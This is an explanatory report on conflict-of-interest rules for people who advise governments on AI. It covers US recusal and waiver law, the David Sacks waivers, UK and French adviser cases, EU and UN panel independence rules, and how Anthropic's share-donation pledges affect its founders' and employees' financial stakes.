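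The national strategy could be worth the most to the employee, but the statute doesn't normally require recusal, because a broad policy affects a large and diverse group. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion in shares could take part too. If the draft came to include a licensing system for frontier developers, both would have to stay out of that part. By then they might already have persuaded the committee to favor voluntary testing, which would make a strict rule less likely.

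Recusal is therefore too strict when it keeps an expert from explaining technical facts about a rule, and too lenient when it lets the same expert shape the policy that will lead to the rule. The justification for its narrow scope is that almost every official owns something that economic policy affects, so a statute that covered broad strategy would disqualify nearly everyone with savings.

Officials who recuse themselves tell whoever assigned them the work and don't take part in it. They usually don't have to put the recusal in writing, so the public may never hear of it. A committee could easily fix this by recording in its minutes who stayed out of each discussion.

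Some FDA advisory committees have nonvoting seats for industry representatives, who may discuss products without a waiver even if they own shares in an affected company. In the regulations' example, a representative who works for and owns stock in one maker of artificial eye lenses can discuss a competitor's lens. A consumer representative on the same panel who owned $30,000 of the competitor's stock would need a waiver. A nonvoting seat would let an AI committee hear from a shareholder throughout its work, but the other members would have to remember whose interests that person represents.

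### Waivers and forced sales

An agency can let an official with a conflict take part by granting a written waiver beforehand. For officials generally, the person who appointed them must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of their work. The agency can consider the size of the stake, how it compares with the official's other assets and how important the official's role is, but the official's good character is not a valid reason for a waiver.

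A separate waiver is available only to special government employees on advisory committees. To grant it, the agency must certify that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. It can consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similarly qualified without the stake.

The general waiver would be hard to justify for the employee with $5 million in Anthropic shares if those shares were most of the employee's wealth. The committee waiver would be more honest, because the agency could admit that the stake was large and explain why it wanted the advice anyway. That argument might be strong if the employee were one of the few people who have tested the latest models for biological weapons risks. But AI expertise is concentrated in companies that pay in stock, so an agency could make the same argument for nearly anyone it liked. The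 agency ought to show that it first looked for candidates at universities and government testing institutes.

Agencies must consult the Office of Government Ethics about a waiver when practicable, and they must send the office a copy. The public can also request copies, though agencies may withhold some details. A waiver makes participation legal, but the person still owns the shares, so listeners have as much reason as before to discount the advice.

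An employee who sells their shares but stays at the company can advise on the testing rule but still not on the company's contract. Section 208 no longer restricts someone who sells and resigns, although the impartiality rule can keep them out of matters involving their former employer for a year.

Some officials who have to sell their holdings can postpone capital gains tax by obtaining a certificate of divestiture before the sale and putting the proceeds into approved investments, such as Treasury securities or diversified funds. An official who bought 60,000 shares at $3 and sold them at $83 would have a gain of $4.8 million and would normally owe about $1.1 million in federal tax at the top long-term rates. The certificate would let the official keep that $1.1 million invested until they sold the replacement assets.

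The tax code excludes special government employees from this relief. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for a full-time government job may qualify, while a colleague who joins a part-time committee pays the tax immediately. Neither can sell unvested equity, and lock-ups delay sales of much of the rest. Many AI company employees will therefore have to choose between recusal, a waiver and turning the appointment down.

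### The AI committees of 2022 and 2024

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on subjects such as competitiveness, research and the workforce. The Commerce Department appointed its first members in 2022, including Anthropic's Jack Clark and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

Much of the committee's work was too broad to require recusal. In 2023, for example, it encouraged government and business to adopt a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks. Clark could have joined that discussion as either a representative or a special government employee, because the framework was meant for organizations of every sort. Had the committee turned to mandatory tests for frontier developers, he could have continued as a representative, but as a special government employee with a founder's stake he would have needed a waiver.

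The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had more powerful members. When the department announced the board in April 2024, its 22 members included Altman, Amodei and the chief executives of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Civil rights leaders, academics and public officials were also members. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on how AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should share responsibility for safety.

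The chief executives' personal stakes were unlikely to mislead anyone. The larger risk was that the companies, as a group, were helping to write voluntary rules that governments might later use as the basis for binding ones, as they often do. Recusing Amodei over his shares would not have removed that risk, because several other company leaders would have remained. The board did not last long enough to show whether this would become a problem, because the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

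### David Sacks's waivers

The best-documented waivers in AI policy went to David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He served as a special government employee while staying at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Staying there was not illegal in itself, because special government employees are exempt from the law that bars private companies from paying federal officials for their government work.

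Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). They kept some stakes in private companies, which are much harder to sell than Bitcoin.

On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington granted Sacks a waiver for his remaining holdings. According to the news site The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning rules for a whole class of companies. By its terms, the waiver would have let Sacks help write cryptocurrency rules but not negotiate a contract with a company he partly owned.

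In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the waiver's reasoning. According to the waiver, Sacks's remaining private cryptocurrency stakes made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. Warren pointed out that his financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not verify the figure. A small percentage can also be a large sum. If he had $1 billion in investments, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, or 760 times the $50,000 exemption for industry-wide rules. Still, the regulations allow agencies to consider a stake's share of a person's assets, which makes some sense because a billionaire can absorb a large loss.

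The White House also gave Sacks a waiver for AI investments in 2025. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That National Public Radio story followed an investigation by The New York Times. The number shows how widely his interests were spread but not their value. "Ties to AI" is also a broad category that can include both AI developers and companies that add an AI feature to another product, such as a chatbot in payroll software.

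Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to a pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He accused the Times of ignoring facts, and the newspaper stood by its reporting.

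His point about the cost fairly answers the charge that he took the job to get rich, but it doesn't settle whether the investments he kept could have influenced his advice. The claim about the ethics office is weaker. Warren quoted the waiver as stating that the White House had consulted the office but made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, which made the consultation less reassuring. An official with no financial interest in a matter doesn't need a waiver to work on it.

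In December 2025, Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for this policy. Sacks's investments could have benefited, but he may well have held the same views without them. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed the policy, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about his judgment, an objection that full divestment would not have answered.

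In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) released in September, eight members of Congress said they suspected that Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit for special government employees, who get lighter ethics rules because they serve temporarily. He would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House counted only the days he did the job, and his firm said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. The public had no record of the days he worked, so it could not check whether he had exceeded the limit.

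By June 2026 Sacks was the former AI czar, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). However, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him Trump's top adviser on AI. Limiting the days an adviser can work does little to limit their influence if they can move to another post and keep the president's attention.

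### The science council and Detachment 201

Sacks and the technology executives on the science council advise on national policy for AI, research and computing. Most of that advice is probably too broad for section 208 to apply. If the members are special government employees, they would need to recuse themselves or obtain waivers when the council considered a narrower matter, such as export rules for advanced chips. They could receive the waiver for advisory committee members, which requires only that the government's need for them outweigh the conflict. Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver had to meet the stricter test that his stake was insubstantial.

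The president has delegated to the White House counsel the power to grant waivers to members of presidential committees. The counsel's office also issued the cryptocurrency waiver. The lawyer who judges whether an executive's stake is acceptable therefore works for the president who chose the executive. Publishing each waiver when the counsel signs it, without waiting for a request, would at least let outsiders examine the reasons.

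No AI task force formed in 2026 appears to have published its own conflict rules. A task force made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but section 208 still applies to each member.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201 to advise on adopting new technology. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI; and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. Days later the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The timing looked bad, but it is not evidence that Weil was involved in the award.

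The Army said that the officers would not share information with their employers or work on projects involving them. Section 208 applies to reserve officers on duty. The exemption for salaries covers only advisory committees, so Weil, unlike a committee member, would have needed a waiver to advise on a rule for all AI suppliers even if he had owned no OpenAI shares. Because OpenAI was private, the public could not look up how much equity he had.

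Keeping Weil away from OpenAI's contracts dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest but left a broader one. If he persuaded the Army to use chatbots for planning, logistics and training, without ever mentioning OpenAI, the company could still expect to win some of the business.

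## Conflict rules in Britain, France, the European Union and the United Nations

US ethics law usually lets advisers keep their shares and limits what they may work on, but other governments have treated shares differently. Britain had one adviser sell his AI holdings and let another keep most of his. The European Union requires members of its main scientific panel on AI to be independent of AI companies, while the United Nations asks members of its AI panel to declare their interests. France gave a shareholder in the AI company Mistral a seat on a government committee, alongside people from Google and Meta.

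### Ian Hogarth sells at a fixed price

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. He owned shares in four companies within its remit: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera.

British appointees to public bodies must declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that may conflict, or appear to conflict, with their duties, whatever its value. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from Britain's science and technology department, records that Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He agreed the remedies for his conflicts with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. He also sold a stake in Faculty, another AI company, although it fell outside the remit.

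The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth at the time of sale. Suppose a chair's stake was worth £100,000 on appointment and £300,000 when sold. The chair would receive £100,000, and so would gain nothing from making the company more valuable before the sale. This solves a problem with private shares, which can take months to sell. But the buyer gains £200,000, and the register doesn't name the buyers, so outsiders can't check whether a chair's friends or business partners benefited.

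Hogarth kept his stake in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it, though the register doesn't include details of the arrangement. He also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions on companies within the institute's remit. The department left out other shareholdings that it judged unrelated to his work, so the public has to trust that judgment.

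### Matt Clifford keeps most of his investments

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in startups. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, an unpaid post he left that summer. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists 15 conditions. He could keep most of his AI investments, but he could not make new ones, and he needed the permanent secretary's written agreement to change the size of existing ones. The same limits applied to his passive investments in funds if his share of any one company was worth more than about £2,500. He also had to stay out of public procurement decisions.

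Clifford had to try to sell Faculty within six months, for no more than its value when he signed the agreement. Unlike Hogarth's fixed price, this ceiling meant he could lose money if Faculty's value fell before the sale, so until then he still had a reason to want the company to avoid bad news.

Another condition required Clifford to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. Taken literally, this would have excluded him, as an AI investor, from much of his job advising on AI. US law avoids this difficulty by not requiring recusal from most broad policy matters, but Clifford's published terms don't specify which AI discussions he had to leave.

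The register named 40 direct investments, including Faculty, but gave no values. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British news site Democracy for Sale, reported investments in nearly 500 technology firms, based on a fuller list obtained through a freedom of information request. The department had earlier refused to publish that list, so officials could check far more than the public could.

Clifford's next conflict came from a job at Anthropic, which he told officials in July 2026 that he planned to take. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials had agreed in August to let him hold both roles if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The plan was announced publicly on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the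 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's inquiry letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA on September 6 but agreed to stay for two months while the government looked for a successor.

ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions between them. For the transition, the government banned new partnerships between the two organizations and told ARIA to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald's letter doesn't mention whether Clifford's job came with Anthropic shares. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) wouldn't have shown them either, because ARIA collects details of personal shareholdings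 but leaves them out of the register.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. He co-founded Mistral in April 2023, held his shares through his consulting company, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. During that time he sat on the government's generative AI committee and campaigned for changes to the EU's AI Act.

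France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) reviews the paid private work of former ministers for three years after they leave office. A former minister risks three years in prison and a €200,000 fine for taking a stake in a company that he supervised, contracted with or advised on in the previous three years. O could not have supervised, contracted with or advised on Mistral as a minister, because the company didn't exist then.

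HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) had approved his consulting company. It barred him from taking stakes in companies he had dealt with in these ways as a minister, and from lobbying his former ministries and former colleagues still in office. For other digital companies, it only suggested that he consult the authority before investing. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, wrote that the authority had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies, but the opinion doesn't go that far. The group put his reported gain on Mistral shares at €23 million.

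In December 2023, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked how someone with this interest could sit on a committee advising the government, and said that O had not declared Mistral to the authority (Sénat, 2023). The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that policing former ministers' conflicts was the authority's job and that private interests had not dictated France's position.

His answer missed part of her question. The authority mainly reviews whether a former minister's new job is compatible with the old one. It doesn't decide whether a shareholder should help shape a new policy. The 2022 opinion was also ambiguous on two points. It required O to seek approval for any new professional activity, but advising Mistral through a consulting company could count either as a new activity or as the work already approved. It also banned him from lobbying ministers who had served alongside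 him. These included Élisabeth Borne, who set up the AI committee as prime minister, but it is unclear whether giving advice she had asked for counts as lobbying.

The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) had cleared him to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, and its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) later cleared his new education company. Both set limits on lobbying, and neither mentions Mistral.

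O answered his critics under oath at a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. He said that his positions had not changed one iota, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said he supported rules for risky uses of AI but objected to later provisions that regulated powerful models whatever their use. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted him as saying in 2022, while still a minister, that "we need more regulation". That quote is compatible with his testimony, because ChatGPT came out after he left office and the European Parliament added obligations for general-purpose models only in 2023. But the rules he opposed were also the ones most likely to burden Mistral, so listeners can't infer much from his consistency about how his shares influenced him.

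O now runs a company that sells AI education products to parents. He regretted that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses, including some affecting children, and said the rules should apply even though they were bad for his business. This part of his testimony deserves more weight because he was arguing against his own financial interest.

The inquiry's chair had begun by asking O to declare any interest that might influence his answers, a question US congressional committees don't routinely ask witnesses. O named Mistral and his new company but did not say whether he still owned Mistral shares. The question is useful, but someone needs to follow up when a witness leaves out details like this.

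### Who can advise the European Union

The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Panel members can formally warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 allows up to 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity.

Article 68 of the act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an Anthropic or Mistral employee can't serve. The rule is less clear for shareholders, because the article sets no limit on the value of a holding. A founder's stake is plainly incompatible with independence, but a professor's few hundred euros of Alphabet shares are a harder case. "Any provider" also includes a small company that sells software for reading medical scans, so a professor who co-founded one would have trouble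 qualifying even to advise on chatbots. Members must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage conflicts.

The Commission used a similar rule when it chose people to draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the act. The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence. This ruled out company employees and anyone with a significant stake in a developer, though the Commission again did not define how large a stake was significant. Company staff could still comment on drafts and meet the chairs, and the rule did not control whom the chairs heard from most often. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the text. The groups said that the companies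 had more access than others, but the Commission denied this.

Company staff can also join the AI Act's advisory forum, whose members come from industry, startups, civil society and academia. Like representative members in the United States, they can serve despite their interest, which other members are meant to balance.

The Commission has been more flexible with individual advisers. In June 2026 it named Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the engineering company Siemens, as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. Siemens had just helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules, according to Politico's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026). *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), a protest letter from campaign groups, quotes the rule that each commissioner must ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the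 adviser's duties.

Snabe agreed to suspend his positions at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an AI software company, but kept the one at Siemens. Someone who suspends a board position stops the work but may keep any shares they own. The Commission saw no conflict in the Siemens role, and its spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that the adviser was there for the innovation side of the policy. That doesn't show that Snabe has no conflict, though it would be a good reason to invite him as an industry representative. *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission later refused to release its assessment, citing privacy.

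### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research on AI's risks, benefits and effects, and they serve in a personal capacity. The first members, appointed in February 2026, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the founding resolution sets no minimum value for disclosure and doesn't require members to sell shares. It bars UN employees, but not company employees, from membership. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so in principle two people from the same AI company could serve.

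This lighter rule is easier to defend for a panel that summarizes evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies, because outside scientists can check a summary of published research. But members also decide which studies and risks deserve attention, and a shareholder could influence those choices without writing anything false. Publishing the disclosures would help readers look for such influence, though the resolution doesn't require it.

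The table compares the main rules. No value means that the rule states no minimum holding.

| Who the rule covers | Treatment of AI shares | Threshold | Who checks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, as UK taskforce chair | Sell those within the remit | No value | Permanent secretary | Terms and main companies, but not amounts |
| Clifford, as UK adviser | Keep most, but don't trade | £2,500 per company, for fund holdings | Permanent secretary | Terms and a partial list |
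| Former French ministers | No stakes in companies they dealt with in office | No value | HATVP | The authority's published opinions |
| EU scientific panel | Must be independent of AI providers | No value | AI Office | Declarations of interests |
| EU code of practice chairs | No interest that could affect independence | No value | European Commission | Names and backgrounds |
| EU special advisers | No conflict with their duties | No value | European Commission | For Snabe, the conclusion but not the assessment |
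| UN scientific panel | Disclose conflicts | No value | UN, during selection | The resolution doesn't require publication |

### Independence and scarce expertise

The same career that creates a conflict often makes someone worth appointing. The UK government's announcement of Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, praised his commercial experience and connections across the AI sector. A rule excluding anyone who had invested in AI would have ruled him out. Requiring a sale let the government use his expertise while removing the largest financial conflicts.

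That solution works better for investors than for employees. Hogarth could sell his Anthropic shares and keep working at Plural. Vesting and lock-ups would keep an Anthropic engineer from selling everything on appointment, and an engineer who had to accept that day's price would miss any later rise. Few people with $5 million in a fast-growing company would accept those terms for a part-time advisory post, and those who did might be unusual in other ways, such as already being rich.

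Excluding company staff does less harm when the government can get their information by other means. The EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a model's developer, so it doesn't need a member who works there to learn how the developer tested it. Documents are a poor substitute for someone who knows which tests the company considered and abandoned, but the panel can question company staff without making them members.

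It is much harder to keep an expert out of a decision when the expert runs the organization. A chair sets priorities, chooses staff and influences discussions long before a decision involves a particular company. Onwurah asked the government whether any conflict was too serious for recusal and required a change of role. McDonald described the safeguards for Clifford and promised a review of the process, but did not say when a conflict would be that serious. It seems reasonable to require a change of role when a chair's employer sells to the agency and works in a field the agency funds.

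Governments should also test the claim that nobody else has the necessary expertise. Ministers appointed Clifford as AI adviser directly, but Sovereign AI, a British government body, considered more than 60 candidates over three months before it hired its managing partner, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). It published its account of the search with her declaration of interests, so outsiders could judge the conflict alongside the reasons for choosing her.

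## Promises to give shares away

Ian Hogarth had to sell AI shares to take a government post. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about $20 billion in shares, but they have promised to give 80 percent of that to philanthropy. If they do, each will personally gain far less from a rise in the share price. But nobody can force them to, and a founder who plans to give billions away may want the price to rise so that there is more to give.

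### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that rich people are obliged to help solve the problem. Forbes then put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026).

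Anthropic repeated the pledge more cautiously in its October prospectus. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Lawyers write such phrases to protect a company from lawsuits, so the wording isn't evidence that anyone plans to back out, but legislators can't treat the money as already given away.

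The promise also narrowed slightly, from 80 percent of the founders' wealth in January to 80 percent of their personal equity in Anthropic in October. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the November listing, and the October version might not cover that cash, as the January version would. Donors can evidently narrow a pledge without breaking it, though the difference here is small next to $20 billion.

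Other billionaires have been slow to give. Fore notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks the very rich to donate most of their wealth, and that critics say most signers have yet to follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). He expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors because they believe the technology could bring disaster or transform the world for the better.

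Even founders who want to give their shares away quickly will have to wait, because their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, although some of their shares become eligible for release after about 180 days. A founder who speaks to a committee in early 2027 will still own nearly everything they pledged.

### How firmly a donor is bound

A revocable pledge binds the donor least, because the donor can cancel the gift by doing nothing. A contract binds the donor more, since the charity could sue for the shares, but charities seldom sue donors. The founders have not named any recipients, so it is unclear who could sue them even if they had meant the pledge to be binding.

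A completed gift to a donor-advised fund cannot be reversed. The fund is an account at a charity, which becomes the legal owner of the shares. The donor can usually claim a tax deduction immediately and then recommend grants, which the charity nearly always approves. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no such requirement, so the money can stay in the account for decades. An outright gift to a charity that decides for itself how to spend the money leaves the donor with the least influence.

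| Instrument | Can the donor back out? | What the donor still has |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable pledge | Yes, at any time | The shares, their votes and all gains |
| Contract to give | Only if the charity agrees or doesn't sue | The shares and votes until the transfer |
| Completed gift to a donor-advised fund | No | A say over grants, and sometimes the votes |
| Gift with no say over its use | No | Nothing but the charity's goodwill |

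Amodei has already given some shares away. Lichtenberg found 4.6 million in donor-advised funds, just under 2 percent of the shares listed under Amodei's name. They were worth about $380 million at the offering price of $83. Amodei no longer owns them but still votes them under proxy agreements. Because they can't make him any richer, they are much better evidence of his intentions than the pledge.

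How a founder gave shares away would matter if the founder joined a federal advisory committee as a special government employee. If the shares had gone to a family foundation and the founder sat on its board, Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, would treat the foundation's stake as the founder's own. It would not do so if the shares were in a donor-advised fund at a charity where the founder held no position, even though the founder might have much the same influence over grants.

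### What a founder would keep

A founder who gives away 80 percent of 240 million shares keeps 48 million, worth about $4 billion at $83. A 1 percent change in the share price would then change the value of the founder's stake by about $40 million, down from $199 million. In the earlier example of slanted testimony on a bill, the founder's expected gain falls from about $10 million to $2 million.

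That is a large reduction, but the remaining $4 billion is still 800 times the stake of an employee with $5 million in shares. The founder would have to give away 99.975 percent to reach the employee's level. The $4 billion is also 160,000 times the $25,000 US exemption for advice on industry-wide rules.

Because the pledge is a percentage, the amount a founder keeps grows with the company. In January, when Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, the 20 percent left after the pledge would have been $740 million. A founder who completed the pledge at the offering price ten months later would keep more than $3.7 billion. A percentage is still better than a fixed sum, because a founder who had promised $16 billion would keep the entire gain from any rise in the share price.

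The founders would keep control of Anthropic after giving the shares away. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a company they own together holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote, and that each founder stays in that company by keeping at least 2 percent of the Class A shares they held at the listing. For a founder who held 240 million shares, that minimum is 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million. A founder who completed the pledge would still have ten times the minimum.

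Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. A founder who kept control but little money would have less financial reason to resist a costly safety measure. But control still matters when a bill would let a regulator block a model's release, because the founders would lose power under such a law however many shares they had given away.

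### Employee donations and the company's match

Anthropic matches the shares that employees give to charity with its own shares. Canelakes describes the terms in plan documents filed with the prospectus. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each one donated by newer staff. About half of its employees take part. Anthropic's job advertisements once offered the three-to-one match on up to half of an equity grant, and later ones offered the one-to-one match on up to a quarter. The company makes the match in non-voting Class N shares.

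TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. If the only matching rates are three-to-one and one-to-one, about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from people on the older three-to-one terms. This is unsurprising because early employees own most of the equity.

The table shows what the maximum match would do to an employee with $5 million in shares.

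| | No gift | Gives half, with a 3-to-1 match | Gives a quarter, with a 1-to-1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $2.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Charities receive | None | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Value of a 1 percent price change to the employee | $50,000 | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| Value of the same change to the charities, until they sell | None | $100,000 | $25,000 |

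The older terms halve the employee's personal financial interest in the share price. But for an employee who cares about the charities as much as their own finances, a 1 percent change in the price now puts $125,000 at stake, compared with $50,000 before. The match can therefore give the most generous staff the strongest reasons to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

This effect ends when the charity sells the shares, but many employees can't give away most of their stock until spring 2027, AsiaOne notes.

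OpenAI does not appear to match its employees' gifts of equity. Its largest charitable commitment is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and received about a quarter of it in a 2025 restructuring. Olson (2026) forecasts in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two companies' listings will create the world's largest charitable organizations. The foundation's stake doesn't reduce what an OpenAI employee owns, so it doesn't reduce that employee's conflict of interest.

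### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic as a company has also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. It could make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

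The fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee program together dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). The founders own about 10 percent of the company, so their pledge, which they can withdraw, accounts for about 8 of those 20 percentage points.

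The fund does not reduce any employee's conflict of interest, because all shareholders bear its cost and a founder owns as many shares as before. It may give staff a new reason to care about the share price, because Anthropic's board can add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share. At that price, 2 percent would be worth about $42 billion.

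Lake says that Forbes expects Jack Clark to be one of the fund's first managers. Clark leads the Anthropic Institute, which publishes evidence on how AI affects jobs and security. If he takes the role, he will advise the public on AI's economic effects while helping to distribute money meant partly to soften them. The amount available will depend on Anthropic's share price.

### Whether a pledge makes a witness more believable

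The best argument for pledges is that a completed gift removes most of the donor's private gain. Even before that, people who promise to give away 80 percent of a fortune may care less about money than most shareholders do. They also promised publicly, alongside six colleagues, so anyone who backed out would look bad by comparison. A legislator could reasonably discount a founder's testimony less because of the pledge, but only a little, because someone who wanted only the good reputation could make the same promise at no immediate cost.

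Supporters can add that founders have little use for more wealth, since nobody's daily life changes between $4 billion and $20 billion. If so, the extra $16 billion wasn't a strong temptation, and giving it up removes little bias. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a 10 percent fall in the share price hurts a founder with $4 billion as much as one with $20 billion, if all their wealth is in the shares.

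A donor may also want the shares to rise so that the gift will be larger. At $83, the 192 million shares that a founder has pledged are worth about $16 billion, and a 1 percent rise adds $160 million. A founder who believes that $5,000 given to the right charity saves a life would expect that increase to save 32,000 people. A licensing bill that cut the share price by 5 percent would then appear to result in 160,000 deaths, and a founder who saw it that way might look very hard for flaws in the bill.

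A committee needs to know whether advice is slanted, and advice can be just as wrong when the motive is generous. This is true even of a wish to save more lives, which most people would admire and no ethics rule would treat as a conflict of interest. Charitable motives may even be harder to correct for, because people who want money for sick children have no reason to feel the guilt that people sometimes feel about wanting it for themselves.

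A donor can deal with both motives by completing the gift early and having the charity sell the shares. If the charity puts the proceeds into a broad index fund, a law that hurts Anthropic will barely affect the donor's giving. The donor would miss any later rise in the share price, which may be why few people with fast-growing shares do this. A witness who has given up that possible gain deserves more trust than one who has only signed a pledge.

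Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025, they moved their stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit. A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally. The transfer ended their private gain, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic grows while it holds the shares.

### Groups that depend on AI money

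A charity that hands out malaria nets can accept Anthropic shares without causing much trouble in AI policy. But a think tank that advises Congress on AI would have a financial stake in the company for as long as it held the shares. Even after selling them, it may hope for another grant from a donor whose wealth depends on the company. Such hopes might help explain why, in Bertrand and colleagues' study of federal rules, nonprofits that received corporate grants tended to submit comments similar to their donors'.

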